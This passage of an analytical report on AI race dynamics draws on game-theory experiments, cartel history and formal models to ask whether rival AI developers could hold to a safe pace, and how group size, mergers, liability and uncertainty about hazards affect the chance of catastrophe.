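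Risk dominance explains some of the remaining failures. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, people cooperated about as often as in single-round games. In one treatment, a cooperator whose partner breached lost eight times what mutual cooperation would have gained. Cooperation was very low, even though the chance of another round was three quarters, well above the half needed to make cooperation an equilibrium. Only 20 people took part, so the exact rate is unreliable. Of these experiments, this treatment is still the closest to a race in which trusting the wrong rival could be ruinous.

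Even risk dominance does not guarantee cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette found high rates of cooperation only where cooperating was the better choice even for a player with little confidence that the other would cooperate. Most players used one of three strategies: always breaching, grim trigger, or tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. People whose previous partner had begun by cooperating were 12 percentage points more likely to begin the next game, with a new partner, by cooperating.

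The players in these experiments knew the odds of another round, but developers do not know theirs. Leopold-Wildburger's *The Shadow of the Past* describes an experiment in which teams knew neither the length of the game nor the chance that it would continue. They changed opponents twice and could use their earlier games to guess how long the next would last. The teams apparently treated the game as if it had a fixed end. A vague end date may therefore protect cooperation less well than theory suggests.

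### Slow unravelling

People cooperate, at least for a while, in games with a known last round, though they never would if they reasoned backwards perfectly. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had 212 students at New York University play games of either four or eight rounds, with payoffs that made cooperation either easy or difficult. Each student played 20 or 30 games, all of the same kind, and changed partners at random after each one.

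In the eight-round game with easy payoffs, cooperation in the first round rose from 79.7% in the first fifteen games to 88.2% in the later ones, while cooperation in the last round fell from 9.0% to 3.0%. The students were learning to cooperate at the start and defect near the end. Among pairs whose cooperation lasted past the first round, the most common breakdown point came about one round earlier with every ten games played.

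First-round cooperation was much lower in the difficult four-round game, averaging 29.1% in the first fifteen games and 19.5% in the later ones. The other two versions show that extra rounds help mainly by making cooperation more valuable. The researchers chose the payoffs so that a player needed the same confidence in the other player, about 41%, in the difficult eight-round game as in the easy four-round game. In the first fifteen games, first-round cooperation was 49.3% in one version and 49.0% in the other, although one was twice as long.

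Embrey and colleagues then fitted a model of how each student learned and used it to simulate a thousand games. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation was still above 80% after long experience but slowly declining. In the other three versions, it soon fell below 10%.

They also describe a longer test by Mao and others, in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. The first breach in a game came earlier as players gained experience, but cooperation had mostly settled at a partial level by the end of the first week. About 40% of the players never breached first, even when holding back lowered their own payoff. A known last round therefore damages cooperation more slowly than theory predicts, especially where cooperation is valuable and some players refuse to breach first. Counting on such players would be risky in a race between two or three developers,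 where one developer's breach may be enough to end cooperation.

### Students playing for cents

The stakes in these experiments were tiny. Students in Dal Bó's 2005 experiment earned $18.94 on average for about an hour, and breaching against a cooperating partner gained them 12.5 or 17.5 cents in a round. The games in the survey lasted 3.12 rounds on average. Cooperation rates from such games are almost no guide to how often AI developers would cooperate. Comparisons between treatments are more useful, because the students played for similar sums in each. They show that people cooperate more when further rounds are likely, when a breach gains little, and when they lose little by cooperating with a partner who breaches. Even so, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko think it is still unclear exactly what determines cooperation in these games.

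Experience is a bigger obstacle than money to applying these results to AI developers. The students learned by making mistakes and starting again with a new partner, which developers cannot do after an irreversible move. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that raising the chance of another round from about 10% to about 90% increased cooperation by about 13 percentage points in a subject's first game and by 61 points in the fifteenth. The first game, where the effect was weak, is the better comparison for a race that happens once. But executives have dealt with the same rivals for years and can pay people to work out the consequences.

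Developers are also organisations, while most of the experimental subjects played alone. Embrey and colleagues report that when Kagel and McGee had pairs decide together in games with a known end, the pairs breached earlier than individuals and cooperation unravelled faster. Each pair tried to breach one round before its opponents but did not allow for the opponents planning the same thing. A company with a strategy department may anticipate its opponents better than two students would, but that would not necessarily make it more cooperative.

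No player in these games could win the contest outright by breaching. The victim could always retaliate if there was another round, and both players usually went on to new partners. The 37.5% limit in the illustration therefore comes from arithmetic alone, and these experiments cannot show whether people would refrain from breaching until they reached it or breach long before.

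## Does cooperation get harder as the number of developers grows?

The calculations so far have mostly involved two developers, but at least eight companies are competing to build the most capable systems. Whether a larger group finds it harder to cooperate depends largely on whether its members must divide the benefits or can each enjoy them in full.

### Shared benefits and divided benefits

Suppose each of *n* developers has one unit of effort each round, such as a month of its best researchers' time. A unit spent on its own products is worth 1 to that developer alone. A unit spent on common safety work is worth *m* to every developer, including the one that contributes it. Economists call this a linear public-goods game. It is a social dilemma if *m* is below 1, so a developer that contributes alone loses by it, and *mn* is above 1, so every developer gains if all contribute.

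If everyone contributes, each developer earns *mn*. A developer that keeps its unit while the others contribute earns 1 + *m*(*n* − 1), so the breach gains it 1 − *m*. Under grim trigger, nobody contributes after that, and each developer earns 1 a round. Putting these payoffs into the two-player threshold, (T − R)/(T − P), gives

δ ≥ (1 − *m*)/(*m*(*n* − 1)).

| Number of developers | Threshold if *m* stays at 0.6 | Threshold if *m* = 1.5/*n* |
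|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.63 |

In the middle column, larger groups cooperate more easily. A developer always gains 0.4 from a breach, but each additional developer adds 0.6 a round to the value of cooperation. In the right-hand column, cooperation gets harder as the group grows, because a unit of safety work always produces 1.5 in total, which is split among all the developers. Full cooperation is worth 1.5 to each developer whatever the group's size, while the gain from a breach rises from 0.25 with two developers to 0.7 with five.

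Profits follow the pattern in the right-hand column. A cartel is a group of firms that agree to keep prices high. *What Determines Cartel Success* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) explains that a larger cartel must split the same monopoly profit more ways. A firm that undercuts the others can still take the whole market for a while. If it does so for one round and earns nothing afterwards, the threshold is 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two firms and 0.8 for five.

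Unlike profits, safety from a global disaster is not used up when more developers share it. Pacing would give AI developers both benefits. An agreement that mainly protects their profits should therefore become more fragile as the group grows, but one that mainly prevents a disaster need not.

### More chances of a mistake

The formula assumes that nobody makes mistakes. Suppose each developer has a 2% chance per round of doing something that only looks like a breach. Under grim trigger, one such accident ends cooperation for everybody. On average, two developers would cooperate for about 25 rounds before this happened, five for about ten, and eight for fewer than seven. Larger groups therefore need milder punishments, even where their threshold is lower.

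Monitoring also takes more work as the number of developers grows. If every developer checks every other, two developers need two sets of checks and eight need 56. A shared inspector would need only eight sets for eight developers, which is a good reason for a large group to set one up.

Trust is also harder to establish with more developers. In the stag hunt with a 50% risk of disaster, a developer needed to be 69% sure that its one rival would pace. To be equally sure that four rivals would all pace, it would have to be about 91% sure of each, assuming they decided independently.

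### One developer is enough

For many irreversible moves, the restraint of most developers achieves nothing if one goes ahead. If each of *n* developers has a probability *p* of making the move, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of them makes it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each developer independently has a 10% chance of making the move, the chance that at least one does is 19% for two developers, 41% for five and 57% for eight. The true figure would be lower if the developers relied on the same evidence and so tended to make the same choice. It would be higher if fear that a rival was about to make the move led developers to rush to make it first.

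This problem can arise even when nobody is selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who all want the common good but judge for themselves whether a step would serve it. If any of them can take the step alone, somebody will take it more often than is best for everyone, because the person with the most optimistic estimate decides. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner may have overpaid, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

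Suppose that publishing a model's weights would do more harm than good, and that each developer estimates the net benefit with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation equals the net harm. A single developer would wrongly conclude that it should publish 16% of the time. With five developers, at least one would reach that conclusion 58% of the time. If they published only after a majority vote, the figure would fall to 3%. Giving each developer a veto would prevent nearly all mistaken releases, but it would also block many good ones. If publishing would instead do a net good of the same size, all five would approve only 42% of the time.

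Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity that would discourage people from acting alone. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site, suggests using a group decision procedure, talking to the others first, or adopting a norm of deferring to them. Its examples of the unilateralist's curse include the introduction of rabbits to Australia, which one party could start and nobody has been able to undo.

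The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who act without permission have often done good, and notes that the 2016 paper concedes that the historical record does not support its principle. This is a serious objection to a general rule of conformity, but it is weaker for moves that could kill everyone, because no historical record could include a case where that had happened.

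### Racing to the Precipice

The model of the unilateralist's curse leaves out competition. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model that includes it. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely.

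The number µ measures how important capability is compared with taking risks. If µ is 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as the difference between the weakest and strongest possible teams. If µ is 5, it gains a fifth of that difference.

A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

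The simplest case is the one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose they all choose the same *s*, and one of them considers lowering its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − *e*. The expected gain is therefore ε*se*/µ. The cost is an extra risk ε in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. Gain and cost balance when

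*s* = µ/(*en*),

or at full safety if that number is above 1. The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(*en*). With *e* and µ both at 1, it is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. The gain from cutting safety does not depend on how many teams there are, but the cost to the team shrinks as the group grows, because a team that loses the race does no harm however careless it was.

In the second case, each team knows only its own capability. It chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the most risk. In the third case, everyone knows everyone's capability. The strongest team always wins, and it needs only enough of a lead that the second team would gain nothing by cutting its own safety. If the leader is ahead by Δ, it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, again up to 1. The average lead is µ/(*n* + 1), which shrinks as more teams join.

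The next table applies the paper's formulas to two and five teams.

| Enmity *e* | Importance of capability µ | What teams know | Disaster risk, two teams | Disaster risk, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Nothing | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 1 | Own capability | 67% | 83% |
| 1 | 1 | All capabilities | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | Nothing | 0% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 2 | Own capability | 19% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 2 | All capabilities | 23% | 45% |
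| 0.5 | 5 | Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 5 | Own capability | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 5 | All capabilities | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams lowers the risk in only one case, where teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge. Splitting teams up would help only in special circumstances, and the new teams would somehow have to forget what they knew about each other.

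AI developers today learn a lot about their rivals from public tests, but less about the models those rivals keep in-house. This puts them between the second and third cases, probably nearer the third, where additional teams always make things worse.

### Why two can be the worst number

The 2013 result depends on the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Polborn drops this assumption in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In Polborn's model, every player uses its technology, and the least restrained player determines the chance of a catastrophe in which each player loses 1. If there is no catastrophe, a less restrained technology has a better chance of winning a prize worth π. A parameter α sets how much the contest favours the strongest player.

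A player that is more careful than the most reckless one loses some of its chance of winning without making anybody safer. In equilibrium, all players therefore choose the same level of restraint, and the player with the most to gain from winning determines how low it is.

Adding players makes the least risky equilibrium safer. Causing a catastrophe is just as fatal to a player however many rivals there are, but a small advantage is less likely to beat four rivals than one. When π is 0.1 and α is 30, so that the strongest player nearly always wins, Polborn's formula gives a 42% chance of catastrophe with two players and 32% with five. But the formula accounts only for small departures from equilibrium. With five players, one could gain by becoming about 5% more reckless, and requiring that no player can gain from such a jump raises the five-player figure to about 38%. Two players is still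 the riskiest number in this example, but by a much smaller margin.

Even the 38% is alarming, because these players value victory at only a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe. The comparison also holds the most reckless player's preferences fixed. In practice, a group of eight is more likely than a group of two to include someone very reckless, and that could easily outweigh the benefit of having more players.

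### Market size and mergers

A year later, Polborn and two co-authors used a different model and reached a different conclusion. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms must divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of them into speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in disaster.

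The model also has a critical market size, above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm. Firms race even above that size because, as Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it safely and nothing to the others, while a disaster costs every firm 100. With two firms and a 40% risk of disaster, building AGI first is worth 20 on average, and letting the rival build it first is worth −40. With five firms and a 60% risk, building it first is worth −20, and letting a rival do so is worth −60. All five firms would be better off if nobody built AGI, but each would still rather build it than let another firm do so. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different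 kind of model, in which investments are options that firms can exercise at any time, and finds a similar "suicide region" where firms rush to deploy despite expecting a loss.

One implication is that merging firms without adding resources makes the race slower and safer. If the merged firm then attracts more money or computing power, AGI always arrives sooner, but the effect on the risk of disaster depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical size. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, and Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. If a merger leaves the market above the critical size, new investment could undo the merger's benefit.

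Who merges also matters. In the 2025 model, if two cautious developers merged, the most reckless developer would still determine the level of risk. Buying the most reckless developer would help only if the buyer's preferences governed the combined company. American and Chinese developers are unlikely to merge with each other, so even if all the developers within each country merged, two rivals would remain. Two is better than eight in the 2013 and 2026 models, but it is the most dangerous number in the 2025 model.

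These models conflict because they rest on different assumptions about what a careless developer risks and gives up, and nobody has settled which assumptions fit AI best. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism and tries to estimate its size. Until someone estimates it convincingly, the models are more useful for identifying what a merger policy depends on than for choosing one.

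### Large groups in the laboratory

Experiments give fairly direct evidence on shared and divided benefits. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, compared groups of four and ten. The larger groups did worse when each member's return from a contribution fell as the group grew, but not when the return stayed the same.

*Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) reports 87 experiments with 1,908 students in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. In each of ten rounds, students divided tokens between a private account, which paid them one cent per token, and a group account, which paid every member less than a cent per token. Since the students knew when the game would end, standard theory predicted that nobody would contribute to the group account.

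*Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism* summarizes experiments in which groups of 40 and 100 contributed more than groups of 4 and 10 when each token contributed returned 0.3 cents to every member. When the return was 0.75 cents, group size made no significant difference. One likely reason large groups contributed more at 0.3 cents is that they had much more to gain. If everyone contributes one token at that rate, each member receives 1.2 cents in a group of 4 and 30 cents in a group of 100.

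Most of these students earned course credit instead of cash, and only six of the experiments used groups of 100. The bigger problem with applying the results to AI is that one student who contributed nothing hardly affected the other 99. The results are good evidence that large numbers alone do not destroy the willingness to contribute, but they don't show that a large group would achieve the unanimous restraint needed to prevent some irreversible moves.

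Adding participants harms cooperation much more when they are dividing profits. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, had participants play firms that choose how much to produce. In markets with two firms, there was some collusion, with firms holding back output to keep prices up. Markets with three firms tended to produce as much as they would if each firm maximised its own current profit. Firms in markets of four or five never colluded, and in some of these markets they competed away nearly all their profits.

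When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth extended the game to 1,200 periods, two-firm markets gradually became more collusive, but none of the four-firm markets did so permanently. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists several other experiments in which smaller groups of firms colluded more, but some of these results apply only when the firms could not communicate. In one experiment, the difference between two and three firms was not significant among professional managers. AI executives can talk to each other in public, so the sharp drop in collusion at three firms probably overstates how hard it would be for them to cooperate.

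### How long cartels last

Cartels provide evidence from real companies with much more at stake. Levenstein and Suslow reviewed studies covering more than a century and found that cartels lasted about five years on average. Many collapsed within a year, many others lasted between five and ten years, and a few survived for decades.

The evidence on whether larger groups find it harder to cooperate is mixed. In one set of American prosecutions, 52% of cartels with ten or fewer members lasted at least six years, compared with 64% of larger ones. Other studies found that cartels lasted longer in industries dominated by a few firms. Investigators may have caught large cartels more easily, and a cartel can formally exist without achieving much. For example, the American beer cartel of the 1930s had more than 500 members and lasted nine years, but it had price wars every year.

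Large cartels nearly always relied on a trade association to organise them. Among the international cartels that prosecutors uncovered in the 1990s, an association or a government played a key role whenever there were more than about half a dozen members. The number of members may therefore matter less than whether somebody collects reports and settles disputes.

Cartels usually ended because new firms entered the market or members disagreed over how to adjust the deal as conditions changed, and only occasionally because of cheating. Successful cartels invested in monitoring and avoided relying on punishment. A later study, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011), found that cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse, while those with a plan for compensating members when demand changed were more likely to last. Retaliation may partly be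 a symptom of a cartel already in trouble, so the finding does not prove that retaliation caused the collapse.

An agreement between AI developers is at risk from competitors outside it. If the three leading American companies slowed down, Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers would have a better chance of catching up. The leaders would have to include them, which would make the agreement harder to run, or leave them out and accept a smaller lead, which may make the agreement pointless.

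A firm that loses customers to a cartel member's secret price cut can usually respond within months, but one breach of an agreement on irreversible AI moves could end the contest. Five years of successful price-fixing therefore does not indicate that AI developers could keep such an agreement for five years.

### Fewer developers and more power

The main objection to mergers is that they would concentrate power. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) reports a warning that one company with a decisive advantage could turn economic dominance into political control and create "a world government dictatorship". A company without rivals would also face no threat of retaliation, and it might still accept risks that the public would refuse.

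The models mostly leave out this harm because the payoffs in them are the developers' payoffs. In the first row of the 2013 model's table, merging five teams into two lowers the risk of disaster from 80% to 50%. If citizens thought rule by the winner would be as bad as a disaster, the merger would not help them, because the model produces a single winner whether there are five teams or two.

If the race is winner-takes-all, power will end up concentrated in one developer even if all eight stay in it, so avoiding mergers only leaves open which one. The case against mergers is stronger if nobody can gain a decisive lead, since several developers could then go on limiting each other's power for years. But the pressure to cut safety is also weaker in that case, so there is less need for mergers.

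Merging companies is also a crude way to reduce the number of independent decisions. In the example of publishing a model's weights, a single developer made the harmful choice 16% of the time, while five developers deciding by majority vote made it 3% of the time. Five separate companies that decided jointly on a few irreversible moves could therefore be safer than one company, and they could still compete in everything else. They would need a way to stop a member that lost the vote from going ahead anyway.

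## Can rivals hold to a safe pace without an outside enforcer?

A developer that nobody can stop may still hold back if it expects its rivals to match whatever it does and the resulting race to leave it worse off. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out when two firms that care only about profit would hold back without a government forcing them to.

### A safety line that moves

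In the model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any moment. Its capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety research advances at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do, and this steadily raises the safety threshold. Both firms face a hazard whenever the leader's capability exceeds that threshold.

A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance. If two level firms race, their profits grow at α − β. If they pace along the safety line, their profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but they face no hazard. With a discount rate *r* and a constant hazard λ above the line, each dollar of current profit is worth

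pacing: 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β))

racing: 1/(*r* + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if the hazard is at least as large as the growth the firms give up, or λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β). If the hazard rises as the firms move away from safety, Fudenberg and Koh instead use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make a race starting from the safety line worth the same.

If a leader's rival will race regardless, slowing from full speed to *g* reduces the leader's growth by (1 − *g*)α, and the rival's progress hurts the leader equally whether or not it slows down. The leader therefore gains by slowing down, at least for a while, only if the effective hazard is above (1 − *g*)α.

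These two cutoffs divide the possible outcomes into three regions. In the paper's example, α is 2, β is 1, *g* is 0.5 and *r* is 3, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If one unit of time is ten years, a firm's own full-speed progress raises its profit by 20% a year, its rival's progress at full speed lowers that profit by 10% a year, and the discount rate is 30% a year.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibrium |
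|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 5% a year | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 5% to 10% a year | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 10% a year | Pacing only |

A hazard in the first row is low only from the firms' point of view. Firms would still race at a hazard just below 5% a year, even though a constant 5% means a 39% chance of disaster within ten years. They count a disaster only as lost profit, and they discount future profit heavily. Pacing would be easier to sustain if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

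Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because the firms then give up less by slowing to its pace. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 1% and 2% a year. This is a strong argument for funding safety research, although it assumes safety research can keep advancing while capabilities stand still. Some of that research may need more advanced models.

### The price of slowing down alone

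The effective hazard in the example is 0.9, or 9% a year, so both racing and pacing are possible. Two evenly matched firms each get 0.4 from pacing, or about 4 years of current profit, and 0.3448 from racing, or about 3.4 years.

Suppose one firm is on the safety line and leads the other by a year of full-speed work. If the leader slows to half speed, the follower needs two years to catch up. There is no hazard in those two years, but the leader's profit stays flat because its own progress adds 10% a year and the follower's removes 10%.

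If the leader slows down and the follower keeps racing after drawing level, the leader will race too, having lost its lead and only postponed the danger. Fudenberg and Koh find that slowing down in this case gives the leader a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. The payoff is slightly lower because the leader spends two years earning a safe but stagnant profit, which would be worth only 0.3333 even if it lasted forever. If the follower instead agreed to hold to a safe pace once it had drawn level, the same slowdown would give the leader 0.3699. Slowing down first therefore lowers the leader's payoff by about 1.5% or raises it by about 7%, depending on what it expects the follower to do after catching up.

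*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control over the pace of AI, warns that a company that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. The example supports the first part of the warning, but the leader's slowdown does make the world safer for two years, and whether it stays safer after that depends on the follower.

Pacing in this model also requires the leader to give up its entire lead, because the follower races until it catches up. An American government determined to stay ahead of China could not accept this, even if it trusted China to stop racing once it caught up.

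The firms must also start close enough to the safety line. If they are already above it, a pause leaves them exposed to the hazard until safety research catches up. With a constant hazard of 9% a year and the other numbers unchanged, two firms level with each other would wait up to about 15 months. If safety research needed longer, they would keep racing. Developers that put off an agreement until their systems are far ahead of safety research may therefore no longer want one.

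### A threat that still works

Firms can also sustain pacing through grim trigger, the threat to race forever once a rival races. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)α and the firms start level on the safety line, this threat sustains permanent pacing if and only if each firm always prefers pacing together to racing together.

The threat works even though a disaster is irreversible, because the breach only starts a race in which a disaster becomes possible. The rival sees the breach immediately and joins in, so in the example the offender gives up 0.4 for 0.3448 and gains no lead. The rival would carry out the threat, since racing is its best reply to a racer when the hazard is below the upper cutoff. If the rival noticed the breach only after a delay, the offender could build a lead first and the threat would be weaker.

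The possibility of a decisive lead would also make pacing harder to sustain. Suppose a breach permanently stops the rival's progress with probability *q* and otherwise starts the usual race. At a constant hazard of 9% a year, the winner's position is worth about 0.53, and pacing fails once *q* exceeds 30%. If victory also immediately doubled the winner's profit, that threshold would fall to about 8%. Fudenberg and Koh's result is therefore encouraging mainly for the part of the race when nobody can win with one move.

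Firms that can reward and punish each other may also use that power to coordinate on risky development instead of pacing. When the hazard is constant and *r* + λ is below α, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing. The firms in the example are too impatient for this, but more patient firms might cooperate this way and endanger everybody.

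### How far a race goes when everyone can see it

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh use a simpler model in which each firm advances at full speed until it stops for good. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so the danger ends when the last firm stops. Each firm immediately sees when the other stops.

Under these conditions, the race always ends between a floor and a ceiling. The ceiling is the point where a firm level with its rival would stop even if the rival went no further, because the hazard has risen to match the proportional gain in profit from continuing. A firm that stops there knows that the other will see it and stop too. Either firm can therefore end the race, and neither gains by letting it continue. The argument also applies to more than two firms.

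The floor is the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never started. In the model, a rival's progress never reduces a firm's incentive to advance, so the last firm to stop has at least as much reason to continue as a firm with no competition.

One of the paper's examples shows how rivalry raises the ceiling. The prize grows at rate *b* with a firm's own technology, and the firms' shares depend on who is ahead. The number γ measures how strongly a lead affects the shares. The hazard starts at λ₀ and grows at rate κ. The ceiling is then

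(1/κ) ln[(*b* + γ/2)/λ₀].

The next table uses the paper's values of 0.3 for *b*, 0.2 for λ₀ and 0.4 for κ. The last two columns give the chance that a disaster strikes before the race reaches the floor or the ceiling.

| γ | Share of a firm one unit ahead | Floor | Ceiling | Disaster before floor | Disaster before ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.01 | 1.01 | 22% | 22% |
| 1 | 73% | 1.91 | 3.47 | 44% | 78% |
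| 2 | 88% | 1.60 | 4.68 | 36% | 94% |

Raising γ from 0 to 1 lets the race go more than three times as far. Fudenberg and Koh also compute an equilibrium in which one firm is expected to stop first, but at γ = 1 both firms still go all the way to the ceiling. Because the firms can see each other, they don't race forever, but with these numbers they would probably not survive long enough to stop.

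The ceiling exists only because stopping is permanent and ends the danger. If the hazard stayed at its last level after both firms stopped, a firm would compare its gain from further progress with λ′/(*r* + λ), where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard is rising. A severe but steady hazard would then give a firm no reason to stop, since the firm would face it either way. With γ at 1, the gain is 0.8 and λ′/(*r* + λ) cannot exceed 0.4, so there would be no ceiling.

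If firms could restart after stopping, the ceiling would also disappear. Threats to resume could push the race further or persuade both firms to stop much earlier. AI developers can restart a paused project, so the model with adjustable speeds describes them better on this point.

### When a shared disaster deters nobody

David Tan, a finance researcher, reaches a much darker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two players race to deploy AGI, which costs *I* and is worth *V* to whoever deploys first. It works safely with probability π. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each player *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

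deploying first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)*D*.

The expected loss from disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. A player therefore deploys as soon as *V* is above *I*/π, however bad the disaster would be.

Suppose that π is 80%, *I* is 10, *D* is 200 and *V* is 50. Deploying first is worth −10 and letting the rival deploy is worth −40, so the player deploys despite expecting a loss. If *D* rises to 1,000, the payoffs fall to −170 and −200, and deploying is still better by 30. In both cases players deploy once *V* passes 12.5, but they break even only at 62.5 in the first and 262.5 in the second. The range of *V* between these two thresholds is the "suicide region", and it widens as the disaster gets worse.

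The result comes from the second payoff. Tan assumes that if one player waits, its rival will deploy at once with the same chance of failure, so the player that waits still faces the full risk of disaster. Tan states this assumption explicitly, calling the opponent's acceleration "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred".

Suppose instead that the rival might wait too, and that both get 0 if nobody deploys. With *D* at 200, a player should wait if it is at least 75% sure that its rival will. With *D* at 1,000, it need only be 15% sure. So the size of the disaster matters a great deal when the rival might wait. In his comparison with nuclear weapons, Tan assumes that a country that holds back preserves the peace, and he likewise finds that a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

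Fudenberg and Koh would agree with Tan that a firm certain that its rival will race should race too, as long as the hazard is below their upper cutoff. Above that cutoff they disagree, because a leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model can gain a period without danger by slowing down, while a player who waits in Tan's model gains no time. Tan's assumption seems closer to the truth in the last days before a decisive deployment, when a rival's system is ready. The assumption is too pessimistic earlier in the race, because developers can still see and respond to each other's moves.

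### Would a smaller disaster help?

Tan thinks a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", would get developers to cooperate only if it led to new rules that changed the payoffs. Many people expect fear to be enough, but fear would make developers raise their estimate of *D*, which has no effect on when they deploy.

But an accident may also show that failure is more likely than people thought, which does matter in his model. If estimates of π fell from 80% to 40%, *I*/π would double from 12.5 to 25, and players would wait for a more valuable prize. In the pacing example, an accident that raised both firms' estimate of the hazard from 4% to 6% a year would make pacing possible, and one that raised it from 9% to 11% would rule out permanent racing. Tan's pessimism is therefore more convincing for accidents that show how bad a disaster would be than for those that show how likely it is.

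### Twice the loss

Tan proposes to counter the cancellation by making only the first player pay. If that player owes an extra sum *L* when its system fails, it deploys only if *V* is above (*I* + (1 − π)*L*)/π. The best total outcome for both players requires waiting until *V* is above (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*)/π, which is 112.5 in the example with *D* at 200. The two thresholds are equal when *L* is 2*D*, or 400. The liability has to cover both players' losses because the cancellation removes even a player's own loss from its decision.

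Tan concedes that nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin. He argues that a smaller liability would still delay deployment, and that the rule is most useful for severe accidents that people survive. Since nobody could collect after an extinction, he wants the player to deposit the money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows.

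That design should need a much smaller deposit than his formula implies. Under the formula, the player loses the deposit only if the system fails, which happens 20% of the time in the example. If a player who deploys without a certificate always loses the deposit, 2(1 − π)*D* is enough, or 80 instead of 400. But an independent party would have to hold the money and issue the certificates, so the players could not run this design alone.

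Even without a fine, sharing the prize would reduce the temptation to go first. In the example, guaranteeing the second player about 44% of the prize would have the same effect as the full liability. The required share approaches half as the disaster gets worse.

### More firms, and firms that disagree

The pacing model has only two firms. Adding a third could make pacing easier. If each rival's progress lowered a firm's profit by 10% a year, three racing firms would see no profit growth, and any hazard would make them prefer to pace together. But all three would have to take part, and in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting the same resources among more firms makes the race faster and more dangerous.

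The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also know the hazard exactly, and uncertainty about it favours racing. Suppose there is an 80% chance that racing is harmless and a 20% chance that it carries a hazard of 45% a year. The average hazard is still 9%, but racing is now worth 4.3 years of current profit, compared with 4.0 for pacing, so the firms would race. A firm can lose its future profits only once, so a very high hazard costs it little more than a fairly high one, while the chance that racing is harmless is worth a lot. Public disagreement about AI risk looks rather like this, with some experts expecting no disaster and others expecting one soon.

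The firms also share the same estimate of the risk. If they did not, the less worried firm could draw the other into a race, as in the one-time game.

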